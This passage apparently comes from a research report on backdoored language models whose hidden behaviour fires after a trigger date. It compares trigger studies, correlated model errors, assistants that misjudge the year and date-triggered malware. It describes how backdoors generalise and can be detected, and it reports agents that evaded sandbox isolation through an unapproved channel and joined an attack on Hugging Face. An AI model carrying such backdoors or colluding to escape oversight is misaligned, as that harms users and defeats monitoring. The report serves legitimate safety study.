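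Haselhorst and colleagues also tested backdoors made by other people. One fires when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and it did not fire on prompts such as "you are now deployed". Another requires two particular lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and it did not fire on requests in a similar archaic style. Each group of similar prompts had only ten members, and zero activations in ten prompts are compatible with a true rate of up to 26 percent.

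One of the group's own backdoors reacts to racist messages from the user, and it is more likely to fire the more racist the message is. A mildly racist remark usually doesn't trigger it. In the theory for a single copy, the width w describes this kind of gradual threshold, but the researchers don't report the curve needed to estimate w.

Neighbours that did not activate the backdoor often still produced unusual activity inside the model. The researchers trained a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary text, then measured where the two still differed. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter produced an unusually large difference, although the model answered them normally. The model may therefore compute how close a prompt is to the trigger and activate the backdoor only when it is close enough. If a date-dependent backdoor works this way, a prompt from late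 2027 could come close to activating it without any sign in the answer.

### Why the results conflict

The results disagree partly because the researchers counted different things. The results for shortened triggers include some background errors, because a model that wrongly labels a review as positive may have misread it, and a model may answer a harmful request for reasons other than the trigger. The results for the Harry Potter backdoor include almost no such errors, because a model is very unlikely to quote Voldemort unless the backdoor has fired.

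The hidden behaviours also differ in how easily they are triggered. Li and colleagues used a program to search for other strings that activate their backdoors. It found mostly meaningless character sequences, which in Llama 2 worked on 80 percent of requests on average, compared with 82 percent for the original triggers. Many different inputs can apparently make such a model answer. A rarer or more specific behaviour may need a closer match to the original trigger.

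Training examples probably matter most. A model trained only to separate triggered prompts from unrelated ones can succeed with a loose rule, such as reacting to "Current year:". A model also trained on near misses must learn where the boundary is. But no one has tested this explanation directly, because the experiments also used different models, triggers and behaviours. It also doesn't explain the Shakespeare and "DEPLOYMENT" backdoors unless their makers used near misses too.

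### What carries over to an inferred date

The results on partial triggers apply mainly to stated dates, where the trigger is a fixed phrase that can be shortened or moved. An inferred date usually has no such phrase, so the model has to combine whatever cues the text contains, much as a speech model combines features of a voice.

The speaker experiments are therefore the closest match to a backdoor that depends on an inferred date. They suggest that such a backdoor would fire less reliably than the 99.6 percent for stated dates, and would miss more often when cues are poor. False activations might come mostly from a few users whose material resembles text from after the trigger date, like the two speakers with Dench's accent. The percentages do not carry over to dates because dates, unlike voices, have a natural order, and the true date moves closer to the trigger date every day.

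The Harry Potter result shows that a model can learn a precise boundary from examples on both sides of it. Such examples are easy to write for a stated date, since one prompt can contain 31 December 2027 and the next 1 January 2028. They are much harder to get for an inferred date, because someone who trains the French chatbot in 2026 has no genuine text from either month. Invented text can mention the dates, but it cannot contain the actual news, prices and software versions that the model would have to infer them from. Nobody can test the boundary on real prompts until those months arrive, and it will probably be less sharp than the one for stated dates.

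## Comparisons across models: how far their errors are shared

Most published comparisons give the same questions to models with different weights, whereas copies of one backdoored model have the same weights and receive different prompts. The comparisons show how much error models share, but not how far the errors of identical copies would differ across prompts. They also matter if several models contain the same backdoor, for example because several companies have built on one compromised open model.

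### Date errors within a family

Van Adrichem and colleagues' month-prompt results include three model families with more than one member. The table gives the date at which each model stops favouring the past tense.

| Family | Training cutoff | Associative dates, from smallest to largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | September 2020 | January 2021, January 2021, July 2020 |
| Llama 3 | December 2023 | April 2023, April 2023, April 2023 |
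| OLMo2 | December 2023 | January 2024, January 2029 |

The three Llama models range from one to eight billion weights, yet their dates all fall in the same month, eight months before their shared cutoff. If each date were equally likely to fall in any month of one year, all three would match by chance less than 1 percent of the time. The two OLMo2 models also share a cutoff, but their dates are five years apart.

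Eight models are too few to show how much of the error a family shares. A standard analysis of variance on their errors puts the shared fraction at about 0.38, but this rises to 0.89 without the OLMo2 pair. Three of the models come from one developer and probably had similar training data, so they are closer to one observation than to three. The results show that models with the same cutoff can have very different default dates, and that models of different sizes can have the same default date. But each date comes from a single prompt without cues, so the table provides no evidence about copies of a model that read different documents.

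Differences in training cutoff can account for most of the gap between unrelated models' default dates. The Pythia and Llama dates are 27 to 33 months apart, mainly because the cutoffs are 39 months apart. The five models in the study with a September 2020 cutoff have dates within eight months of one another. If models with cutoffs years apart contained the same backdoor, their default dates would also differ by years, even if their errors relative to the cutoff were identical.

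### Agreement on wrong answers

Much larger studies have examined errors unrelated to dates. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results. The one from the model-hosting site Hugging Face covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm covers 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong option.

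When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option an average of 42 percent of the time on Hugging Face and 60 percent on Helm. Choosing at random among the wrong options would give about 13 and 33 percent. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5 percent of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They defined a model's error as its rating minus a human rating, and measured the correlation between two models' errors. The table shows the correlation for a baseline pair, two models of average accuracy from different developers, and how much each factor adds. The last row combines the effects for two models that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average.

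| | Hugging Face | Helm | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline pair | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0.653 |
| Same developer | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 (not significant) |
| Same architecture | +0.076 | not available | not available |
| Both models more accurate | +0.050 | +0.135 | +0.086 |

On Helm, accuracy mattered much more than the developer for how far models shared errors. Part of this may be a selection effect. Accurate models mostly miss hard questions, which may have one especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

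Developers' names also don't reliably show whether two models are related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that connects the two models.

More recent models show a similar pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent.

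Manrique and colleagues grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer, and the groups matched ability more than developer. Claude Opus 4.5 was grouped more closely with Gemini 3.1 Pro than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agreement of this kind is weaker evidence of shared errors because it includes correct answers. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time must agree on at least 80 percent of questions.

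All these studies use one answer per model and question, so they can't separate a model's habitual errors from chance ones. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) asked 38 models questions from ten benchmarks, and asked each question five times. That gives up to 25 pairs of answers per question for any two models. Among the pairs with at least one wrong answer, they counted how often both answers were wrong in the same way, then rescaled the result so that zero is the rate expected by chance and one is the maximum possible.

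They tested whether models that write alike also fail alike. Similarity of meaning made almost no difference. The average score was 0.141 for the fifth of model pairs with the most similar answers to open-ended prompts, and 0.139 for the fifth with the least similar. A second measure of similarity used a compression program, which shortens two texts more when they share patterns. After a correction for how often each character occurs, the score was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar.

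These scores look low compared with the percentages from Kim and colleagues, partly because Tieman and Markou estimate chance agreement from how often the other 36 models choose the same wrong answer. If nearly every model favours one wrong option, most of that agreement counts as chance. An error about the year would therefore add little to the score if all models shared it.

### Why agreement is not ρ

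In the threshold model, ρ is the fraction of the variance in date errors that all copies share. Agreement on wrong answers can be high even when ρ is 0, and it can be 0 even when ρ is 1.

If two copies each get the year wrong on a fifth of all days, independently of each other, and always infer 2026 when they are wrong, they agree on every day when both are wrong, but their errors are uncorrelated. If instead one copy is behind the true date by an amount that varies between 3 and 15 months, and the other is always exactly one month further behind, they never infer the same month, but their errors are perfectly correlated.

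Studies of numerical errors come closer to measuring ρ, but they also need careful interpretation. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers had since become known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 and ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across the three pairs. The average was 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people and concludes that the three models act almost like one forecaster.

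The correlation of 0.77 is weaker evidence than it seems. Spiro defines each error as the forecast p minus the outcome o, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Both models' errors therefore contain the same outcome. If two models' forecasts had nothing to do with each other or with the outcome, but had the same variance, the correlation between their errors would still be

$$\frac{\text{variance of } o}{\text{variance of } o + \text{variance of } p}$$

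If half the outcomes are yes and the forecasts have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the forecast errors can have a correlation of 0.8 even when the forecasts are unrelated. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore possible without any similarity between the forecasts. The comparison with people is also uncertain, because the human range comes from another paper and may not include the same effect.

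Two models' errors on the same question differ by as much as their forecasts do, because the outcome is the same for both. Spiro's published scores imply that these differences have a standard deviation of 24 to 29 percentage points, depending on the pair, so the forecasts often differed widely, though the models may still share many errors. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. A correlation does not measure this shared average error. In the threshold model, it is part of the lag, b, which delays all copies equally whatever the value of ρ.

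### Numerical estimates and groups of models

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem of yes-or-no outcomes by using rough numerical estimates. Fifteen models gave repeated answers, and the paper measures their errors in powers of ten. The errors of single answers from different models correlated at 0.591. Averaging each model's repeated answers first raised the correlation to 0.827, though a few extreme questions inflated this figure and more robust methods gave 0.60 to 0.69. Errors were not distinguishably more correlated between models of the same family than between other models.

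The two main figures give a rough estimate of how far errors are shared when the weights are identical. Averaging removes most of the random variation between answers, so the errors in two answers from the same model to the same question should correlate at about 0.591/0.827, or 0.71. On this estimate, replacing one model with another lowers the correlation only to 0.59. The rest of the variation between one model's answers seems to be independent chance, because in the paper the correlation between repeated answers was close to zero once the average error for each question was subtracted.

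This correlation arises because the copies would answer the same question, so identical copies might not share about 70 percent of their date error when their questions differ. If most of a model's error depends on the question, copies that receive different questions could have mostly separate errors. The same data would fit a high ρ for copies that all read one news story and a low ρ for copies that each read their own firm's files.

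Even moderate correlations make a group much less varied than its size suggests. If n answers have an average correlation of r, they contain about as much independent information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

unrelated answers. For 30 answers and r = 0.591, this is 1.65. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models that labelled the same items had an average error correlation of 0.391, which makes them worth 2.18 independent models. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of about 1,000 items, where independence predicts less than one item.

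*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested a one-factor model like Vasicek's, which is the basis of the earlier formula for a group of copies. The paper compared 67 language models on 298 hard mathematics problems and estimated an average tetrachoric correlation of 0.69. This is the correlation between two hidden, normally distributed quantities that would reproduce the observed pattern of right and wrong answers. All 67 language models failed on 13 problems, about eight times as many as the one-factor model predicted. With only 13 cases, the uncertainty is large (4.5 to 16 times). The paper's preferred estimate, from comparisons at equal correlation, is a more cautious 2.5 to 3.3 times.

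The tetrachoric correlation is the measure in these studies most similar to ρ, because it also describes hidden quantities behind a yes-or-no result. The excess of joint failures suggests that the one-factor formula may understate how often nearly all copies are on the same side of the trigger date. But the comparison has limits, because some mathematics problems may be too hard for all current models, and dates have no obvious counterpart.

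### What it would take to estimate ρ for dates

None of these studies measures ρ for dates. To do so, a researcher would need several models, many copies of each with their real prompts, and the inferred date of every copy on the same day. Averaging over many requests per copy would remove the fresh error. The remaining variance would then divide into a part between models and a part between copies of one model:

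$$\rho = \frac{\text{variance between models}}{\text{variance between models} + \text{variance between copies of one model}}$$

If average errors had a standard deviation of five months across models, and errors had a standard deviation of three months across copies of one model, ρ would be 25/34, or about 0.74. Both standard deviations are invented.

Comparing the copies on the same day matters because their errors can correlate over time even when the copies disagree about the date. Suppose one copy always assumes the date is January 2024 and another always assumes it is January 2026. Both errors grow by one month each month, so they correlate perfectly over a year, even though their assumed dates are always two years apart.

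A tester studying one model doesn't need ρ. The shared error has only one value for that model, so the average error of its copies gives the midpoint of the changeover, provided the error stays the same until then. The standard deviation between copies gives the changeover's length. With a standard deviation of three months, going from 10 to 90 percent of copies active would take 7.7 months. ρ is mainly useful for predicting a model's behaviour before measuring it.

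The researcher would also have to choose between the declarative and the associative year, depending on which one the backdoor follows.

### How much copies of one model vary

The tuned OLMo2 models of van Adrichem and colleagues gave the same year for all ten wordings, but the probability of that year varied with the wording, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points in the smaller model and 26 in the larger. If the software samples words at random, two copies of a model may therefore give that year at quite different rates when their users ask in different ways.

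The subject of a conversation can matter more. In the test with 18 changing facts, the researchers also worked out the years in which each answer would have been right. For example, naming PyeongChang as the most recent host of the Winter Olympics implies a year between 2018 and 2021. No model's answers all implied the same year. The tuned models gave a current answer to 25 percent of the questions and mostly declined to answer the others. If the backdoor relied on such facts, two copies of the same model could therefore infer different years when one discusses sport and the other discusses politics.

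Random sampling also produces some variety among one model's answers. Tieman and Markou collected 50 answers from each of their 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts and scored how much the answers differed in meaning, with zero for identical meanings. Two answers from the same model differed by 0.197 on average. The averages for individual models ranged from 0.134 to 0.273, so every model's repeated answers stayed fairly close in meaning. The average difference between answers from two different models ranged from 0.159 to 0.388, depending on the pair. Because these ranges overlap, repeated answers from a relatively varied model can differ as much as answers from two similar models.

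Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wu and colleagues (2024), which found that one model's answers to a task varied little and that changing the temperature or the prompt did not fix this. For example, the code a model wrote was less varied than the code in its training data. This is evidence that copies of a model doing the same task do not make large errors independently of each other. It is weaker evidence about copies given different documents, because the documents change the task as well as the wording.

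None of these studies compares one model's date errors across languages or groups of users. Language could plausibly matter, because a language with little recent training text might have an earlier default year. Tieman and Markou removed 75 answers that contained many Chinese characters to keep the choice of language from dominating their comparison. The files users paste and how often they mention recent events could also affect the errors, but the size of that effect is unknown.

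### Whether copies would scatter or stay together

Errors may be scattered across copies because the copies read different material, and a model's errors depend heavily on what it reads. Similarly, the speech backdoor described earlier fired wrongly on clips of two speakers but not on those of 14 others with the same accent. Changing from a year prompt to a month prompt moved the larger OLMo2 model's date by about five years.

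Copies of a model are most likely to agree on the date when they receive no cues, because they all fall back on the same default year. News could also lead copies to agree. If many users mention the same election, copies with identical weights will probably date it similarly, even when they are wrong. But this affects only the copies whose users mention the news, and only if the model can date the event. A correct date in the prompt also makes copies agree, but it does so by removing most of their error, so their backdoors can all activate on the right day.

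A real population would probably contain all these kinds of copy. Suppose 10,000 firms use the French chatbot, and its backdoor follows any date in the prompt. Four thousand copies have the correct date in their prompts. Another 3,000 have no cue and always default to 2026. The remaining 3,000 infer the date from their own files, with a lag of nine months and a separate, fixed error of six months. These proportions are invented.

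On 31 December 2027, about 200 copies answer in French, all from the group that relies on files. The next day, about 4,200 do. The number rises to about 5,500 by October 2028 and eventually approaches 7,000, while the copies without cues never switch. A single value of ρ can't describe this pattern, because the threshold model assumes that the separate errors form one bell curve. The first copy that relies on files would switch around the beginning of 2027, so the maker could have about a year of warning before 4,000 copies switch at once.

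## Records from use: assistants with the wrong date and malware on wrong clocks

The French chatbot combines a hidden behaviour with an uncertain date, and records from everyday use show each of these separately. Assistants without a backdoor have inferred the wrong year and acted on it. Viruses and worms have carried hidden behaviour that starts on a set date, but they read the date from the computer's clock, which is usually right.

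### Assistants that rejected the right year

Van Adrichem and colleagues, citing Willison and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, note that a model may refuse reasonable requests when it misjudges the date. Karpathy's best-known example is Google's Gemini 3, which he could use one day before its release on 18 November 2025. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* reports that the model did not accept the year when he told it. Its replies kept giving the year as 2024, rejected his attempts to prove otherwise and suggested that he was trying to mislead it, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion About*. A Google search led the model to accept the year, and it then wrote that it was suffering from "a massive case of temporal shock".

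Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model's training data ran only through 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. Karpathy's word was therefore the model's main evidence that the year was 2025. If the French chatbot reacted the same way, it would reply in English to a user who said that today was 2 January 2028, and it could then switch to French in the same conversation after a web search. All three reports describe Karpathy's experience, so they count as one case. He gave the date as a user, so the case doesn't show how the model would have treated a date in its system prompt.

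A date error can also be much harder to see. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a newsletter writer who asked Gemini 3 to edit non-fiction about recent events in AI. In the reasoning summary that Google shows users, the model treated the text as a purely fictional scenario set in 2025. It then edited the text for flow and clarity. Someone who read only the edited version might not have noticed that the model had the wrong year.

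Both users saw the same error, as expected if copies of a model share a default year. But these cases can't show how often the error occurs, because people publish striking failures and rarely mention conversations in which the model accepted the date.

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in assistant. In *Cursor+Sonnet4 thinks it's 2024?* (2025), a thread on its forum, a user complained that Claude Sonnet 4 kept adding "2024" to its web searches in May 2025. Telling the model the date seemed to help. A search had corrected Gemini 3, but a search for "2024" tends to return older pages, which could confirm the error. Internet access therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will infer the correct date.

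### Which assistants get the date by default

According to one reply in the *Cursor+Sonnet4 thinks it's 2024?* thread, Cursor's prompt contained no date. The reply defends leaving it out on the grounds that it would often conflict with other dates in the prompt and in attached files.

Mammouth, a service that offers Claude and other companies' models, has a help page for customers who wonder why Claude says its knowledge ends in 2023. According to the page, Claude doesn't know its own version or the current date without the system prompt that Anthropic's apps supply. The page's example prompt gives the current date and April 2024 as the end of Claude's knowledge. Developers who add the same prompt should get the same answers as in the app.

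OpenAI's API supplies the date to the model even when developers add their own system prompt. When Willison added one instructing GPT-5 to speak French, the model gave the right date in French.

| Model and interface | Is the current date in the prompt by default? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Anthropic's apps | Yes (early 2026) | Anthropic |
| Claude through the API | Not from the apps' system prompt | Anthropic |
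| GPT-5 through OpenAI's API | Yes (August 2025) | Willison |
| Llama 3 | Yes, in its system prompt | van Adrichem and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4 in Cursor | No (May 2025) | *Cursor+Sonnet4 thinks it's 2024?* |

Copies with the same weights can therefore have very different date errors. If the French chatbot followed stated dates and the company that made it supplied them only in its own app, the app would switch to French on 1 January 2028, while products built through the API could stay in English for years. Companies also change whether they supply the date by default, so a survey of these defaults is soon outdated.

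### Michelangelo, a trigger that lasts one day

The Michelangelo virus spread on floppy disks in the early 1990s and overwrote data on the hard disk on 6 March, the artist's birthday. CERT/CC (1992), an American centre that coordinates responses to computer security problems, advised everyone to check for it before that day.

Cluley explains in *Memories of the Michelangelo virus* that the virus's trigger depended on the computer's own clock. A computer whose clock was two days fast would have lost its data on 4 March, and one two days slow would have lost it on 8 March. Unlike the French chatbot, which stays active after its trigger date, the virus could act on only one day a year. A computer that was off that day escaped until the next year.

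The Los Angeles Times (1992) suggested three ways to avoid the virus. Owners could leave the computer off on 6 March, start it on 5 March and keep it running until 7 March, or change the clock. The second method worked because the virus checked the date when the computer started. In 1995, 6 March fell on a weekday for the first time in three years, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer Virus Update* warned that many business computers would be at risk. Similarly, a copy of a chatbot that receives no requests on the trigger date can't show its hidden behaviour that day.

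The antivirus pioneer John McAfee estimated that up to 5 million computers could have the Michelangelo virus. But when its trigger date came in 1992, people had found it on only a few thousand, according to Trend Micro's *The Michelangelo Virus, 25 Years Later*. This count covers infected computers, whether or not they lost data. McAfee's estimate may have been far too high, or the publicity may have led many people to remove the virus before then.

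Cluley credits a researcher named Riordan with finding the trigger date in the virus's code, so the publicity did not depend on the virus firing early. A language model's hidden rule is part of its weights, where nobody can simply read it, so early firings could matter much more as a warning.

### Code Red and the change of date on 20 July 2001

Code Red was a worm, a program that spreads between computers without human help. It infected machines running Microsoft's web server software. From the 1st to the 19th of each month, it tried to infect other machines. On the 20th it was meant to start flooding a White House web server with traffic, and from about the 28th it lay dormant.

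Moore, Shannon and claffy, in *Code-Red* (2002), measured the worm's spread by recording attempts to reach unused addresses on three research networks. They counted more than 359,000 infected addresses on 19 July 2001. Most stopped trying to infect others in the hour before midnight UTC, the time the worm was due to switch from spreading to attacking.

The theory predicts such a sudden change for a group with very small date errors. The worm used universal time, so machines in Korea and the United States switched together. Many machines may have seemed to stop slightly early because of how the stops were measured. Moore and colleagues dated each stop by the last attempt they recorded. By that evening they were relying partly on a sample of the traffic, so a machine could easily have continued for a while after its last recorded attempt.

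The attack failed. Moore and Shannon (2001) explain in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* that the worm targeted a fixed IP address and first checked whether a server there was answering. Defenders could therefore disable the attack easily. They also had advance notice, because two researchers at the security company eEye had begun analyzing the worm's code on 13 July.

### What the machines with wrong clocks did

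Some machines went on trying to infect others in late July because their clocks were wrong. In a message published in *The Register, Vmyths & My Code Red Advisory* (Gibson, 2001), eEye's Marc Maiffret mentioned logs of about 2,000 such machines. That is about 0.6 percent of the addresses infected on 19 July, but the true share is uncertain because one company's logs may have missed many machines. Counting addresses can also overstate the number of machines, because internet providers often give the same machine a new address. Moore and colleagues saw two million infected addresses in the first half of August, but never more than 143,000 active in any ten-minute period.

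The worm checked only the day of the month. On 30 July, a clock two days fast read 1 August, and a clock eleven days slow read 19 July. Either error would have kept the worm spreading. A clock set to an arbitrary date reads between the 1st and the 19th about 62 percent of the time. If all the wrong clocks were set to arbitrary dates, 2,000 active machines would imply about 3,200 machines with wrong clocks.

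These stragglers had little effect at first. Maiffret wrote that most of the machines they reached had the right date, so new copies of the worm did not spread further. Experts disagreed about whether wrong clocks would restart the worm on 1 August. In an advisory of 26 July, CERT/CC (2001) predicted that they would, and Gibson argued that a single machine with a wrong clock would be enough. Bellovin (2001), a network security researcher at AT&T, found this less plausible. He was replying to someone who thought the danger on 1 August was the release of new copies, and he pointed out that this danger was not specific to that day.

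Testers also disagreed about whether dormant copies would become active when the month changed. In *tcpdump traces of CodeRed (lab environment)*, Paul first thought they would. He then let the worm run for more than 12 hours into the new month and concluded that a dormant copy stays dormant.

The worm returned, and Moore and colleagues counted about 275,000 infected addresses on 1 August. The number grew over many hours, and the busiest hour began at 14:00 UTC. If most dormant copies had become active at midnight, the number should have jumped at once. The slow growth therefore fits Paul's conclusion, unless the copies became active hours apart.

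Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, attribute the return to machines with inaccurate clocks. They describe the worm's growth with the logistic equation,

$$a(t) = \frac{e^{K(t-h)}}{1+e^{K(t-h)}}$$

Here a is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, t is the time in hours, and h is the time when a reaches one half. K is the number of other machines each infected machine infects per hour at the start. Staniford and colleagues estimated K at about 1.8 in July and 0.7 in August.

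With a K of 0.7, the number of infected machines at first doubles about every hour. The worm would need about 18 hours to infect half of 275,000 machines if it started from one, and about seven hours if it started from 2,000. New infections should peak near the halfway point, and the observed peak came 14 to 15 hours after midnight, which fits a start from about ten machines. The estimate is rough because K probably changed during the day as people turned office computers on and off. It suggests that a very small number of machines could have restarted the worm, but it doesn't rule out that somebody released a few new copies instead.

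If wrong clocks did restart Code Red, it survived because its copies got the date wrong independently of one another. If every clock had been right, all the copies would have stopped spreading in late July, and because dormant copies never woke, none could have infected anything in August. Staniford and colleagues report that the worm returned every month and, for unknown reasons, grew stronger each time. Wrong dates don't have this effect on the French chatbot because its hidden behaviour doesn't spread from copy to copy.

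### Whether the stragglers gave useful warning

The machines with wrong clocks showed that the worm was still active during the roughly eleven days before 1 August. Defenders also knew from its code when it would return. On 30 July, the FBI and private companies urged administrators to repair their servers. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Code Red’ Unleashed on the Web* reported that they could give this warning in advance because the worm had a fixed restart time.

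Many administrators did not act on the warning. Moore and colleagues tested 10,000 of the addresses from the July outbreak each day. In the last week of July, the number of repaired machines rose by only about 1.5 percent a day. The repaired share rose from 32 to 64 percent only after the worm had returned. On 14 August, the share was about 60 percent in the United States, 20 percent in Korea and 13 percent in China. The researchers called for better communication with countries where English is not the main language.

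Staniford and colleagues inferred from the lower K that slightly more than half the vulnerable machines were no longer at risk by 1 August. The daily survey is more direct evidence about repairs, because a lower K could have other causes, such as internet providers blocking the worm's traffic.

The earlier calculation of the first copy's lead assumed that one maker could withdraw the chatbot within three months. That is realistic if all the copies run on the maker's servers. If the maker has published the weights and thousands of firms run their own copies, each firm has to act, as the owners of infected servers had to in 2001, and a long warning may achieve much less.

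### How clock errors differ from a model's date errors

Each infected machine had its own clock, so an error on one did not make an error on another more likely. Most errors were too small to matter but a few were large, so a bell curve describes them poorly.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 percent of clocks are typically wrong by a year and the rest are exact. Then 99 percent of the machines would switch at the same moment. The spread of the clock errors is 1.2 months, however, and the formula for copies with separate errors would give about three months for going from 10 to 90 percent active. Someone who knew only the spread would therefore badly underestimate how many machines act together.

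The Code Red machines changed their behaviour together because nearly all their clocks were close to right. Copies of a language model could do the same if almost all of them had the correct date in their prompts. Without a date, they may all have the same large error. For example, copies of the French chatbot with the same outdated default would all stay in English on the trigger date.

A clock that is eleven days slow still moves forward, so a worm on that machine reaches every date eleven days late. But a model's default year stays fixed, so a copy of the model that relies on it may never reach the trigger date.

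These differences are a matter of degree. Many clocks can share an error if they take the time from one faulty server. Copies of a model can make mostly separate errors when their users give them very different documents.

### Agents that exchanged messages

Copies can also act together without a common date. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (closed-off test environments) used an unapproved shared channel. METR also found, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 of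 them took part in the attack.

The incident shows that agents meant to work in isolation can join a common effort after exchanging messages, though it involved no backdoor or trigger date. About 500 agents did not join. The figures can't show how many of the others would have acted the same way without the messages, because the agents were taking the same test and may have had similar training.

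When a backdoor depends on an inferred date, messages between copies could change their errors about the date. A copy with the correct date in its prompt could pass it on to copies that had no cue, which would reduce their lag. A copy with a wrong date could pass that on too, making its error a shared one. A value of ρ measured on isolated copies might therefore be too low for copies that can exchange messages.
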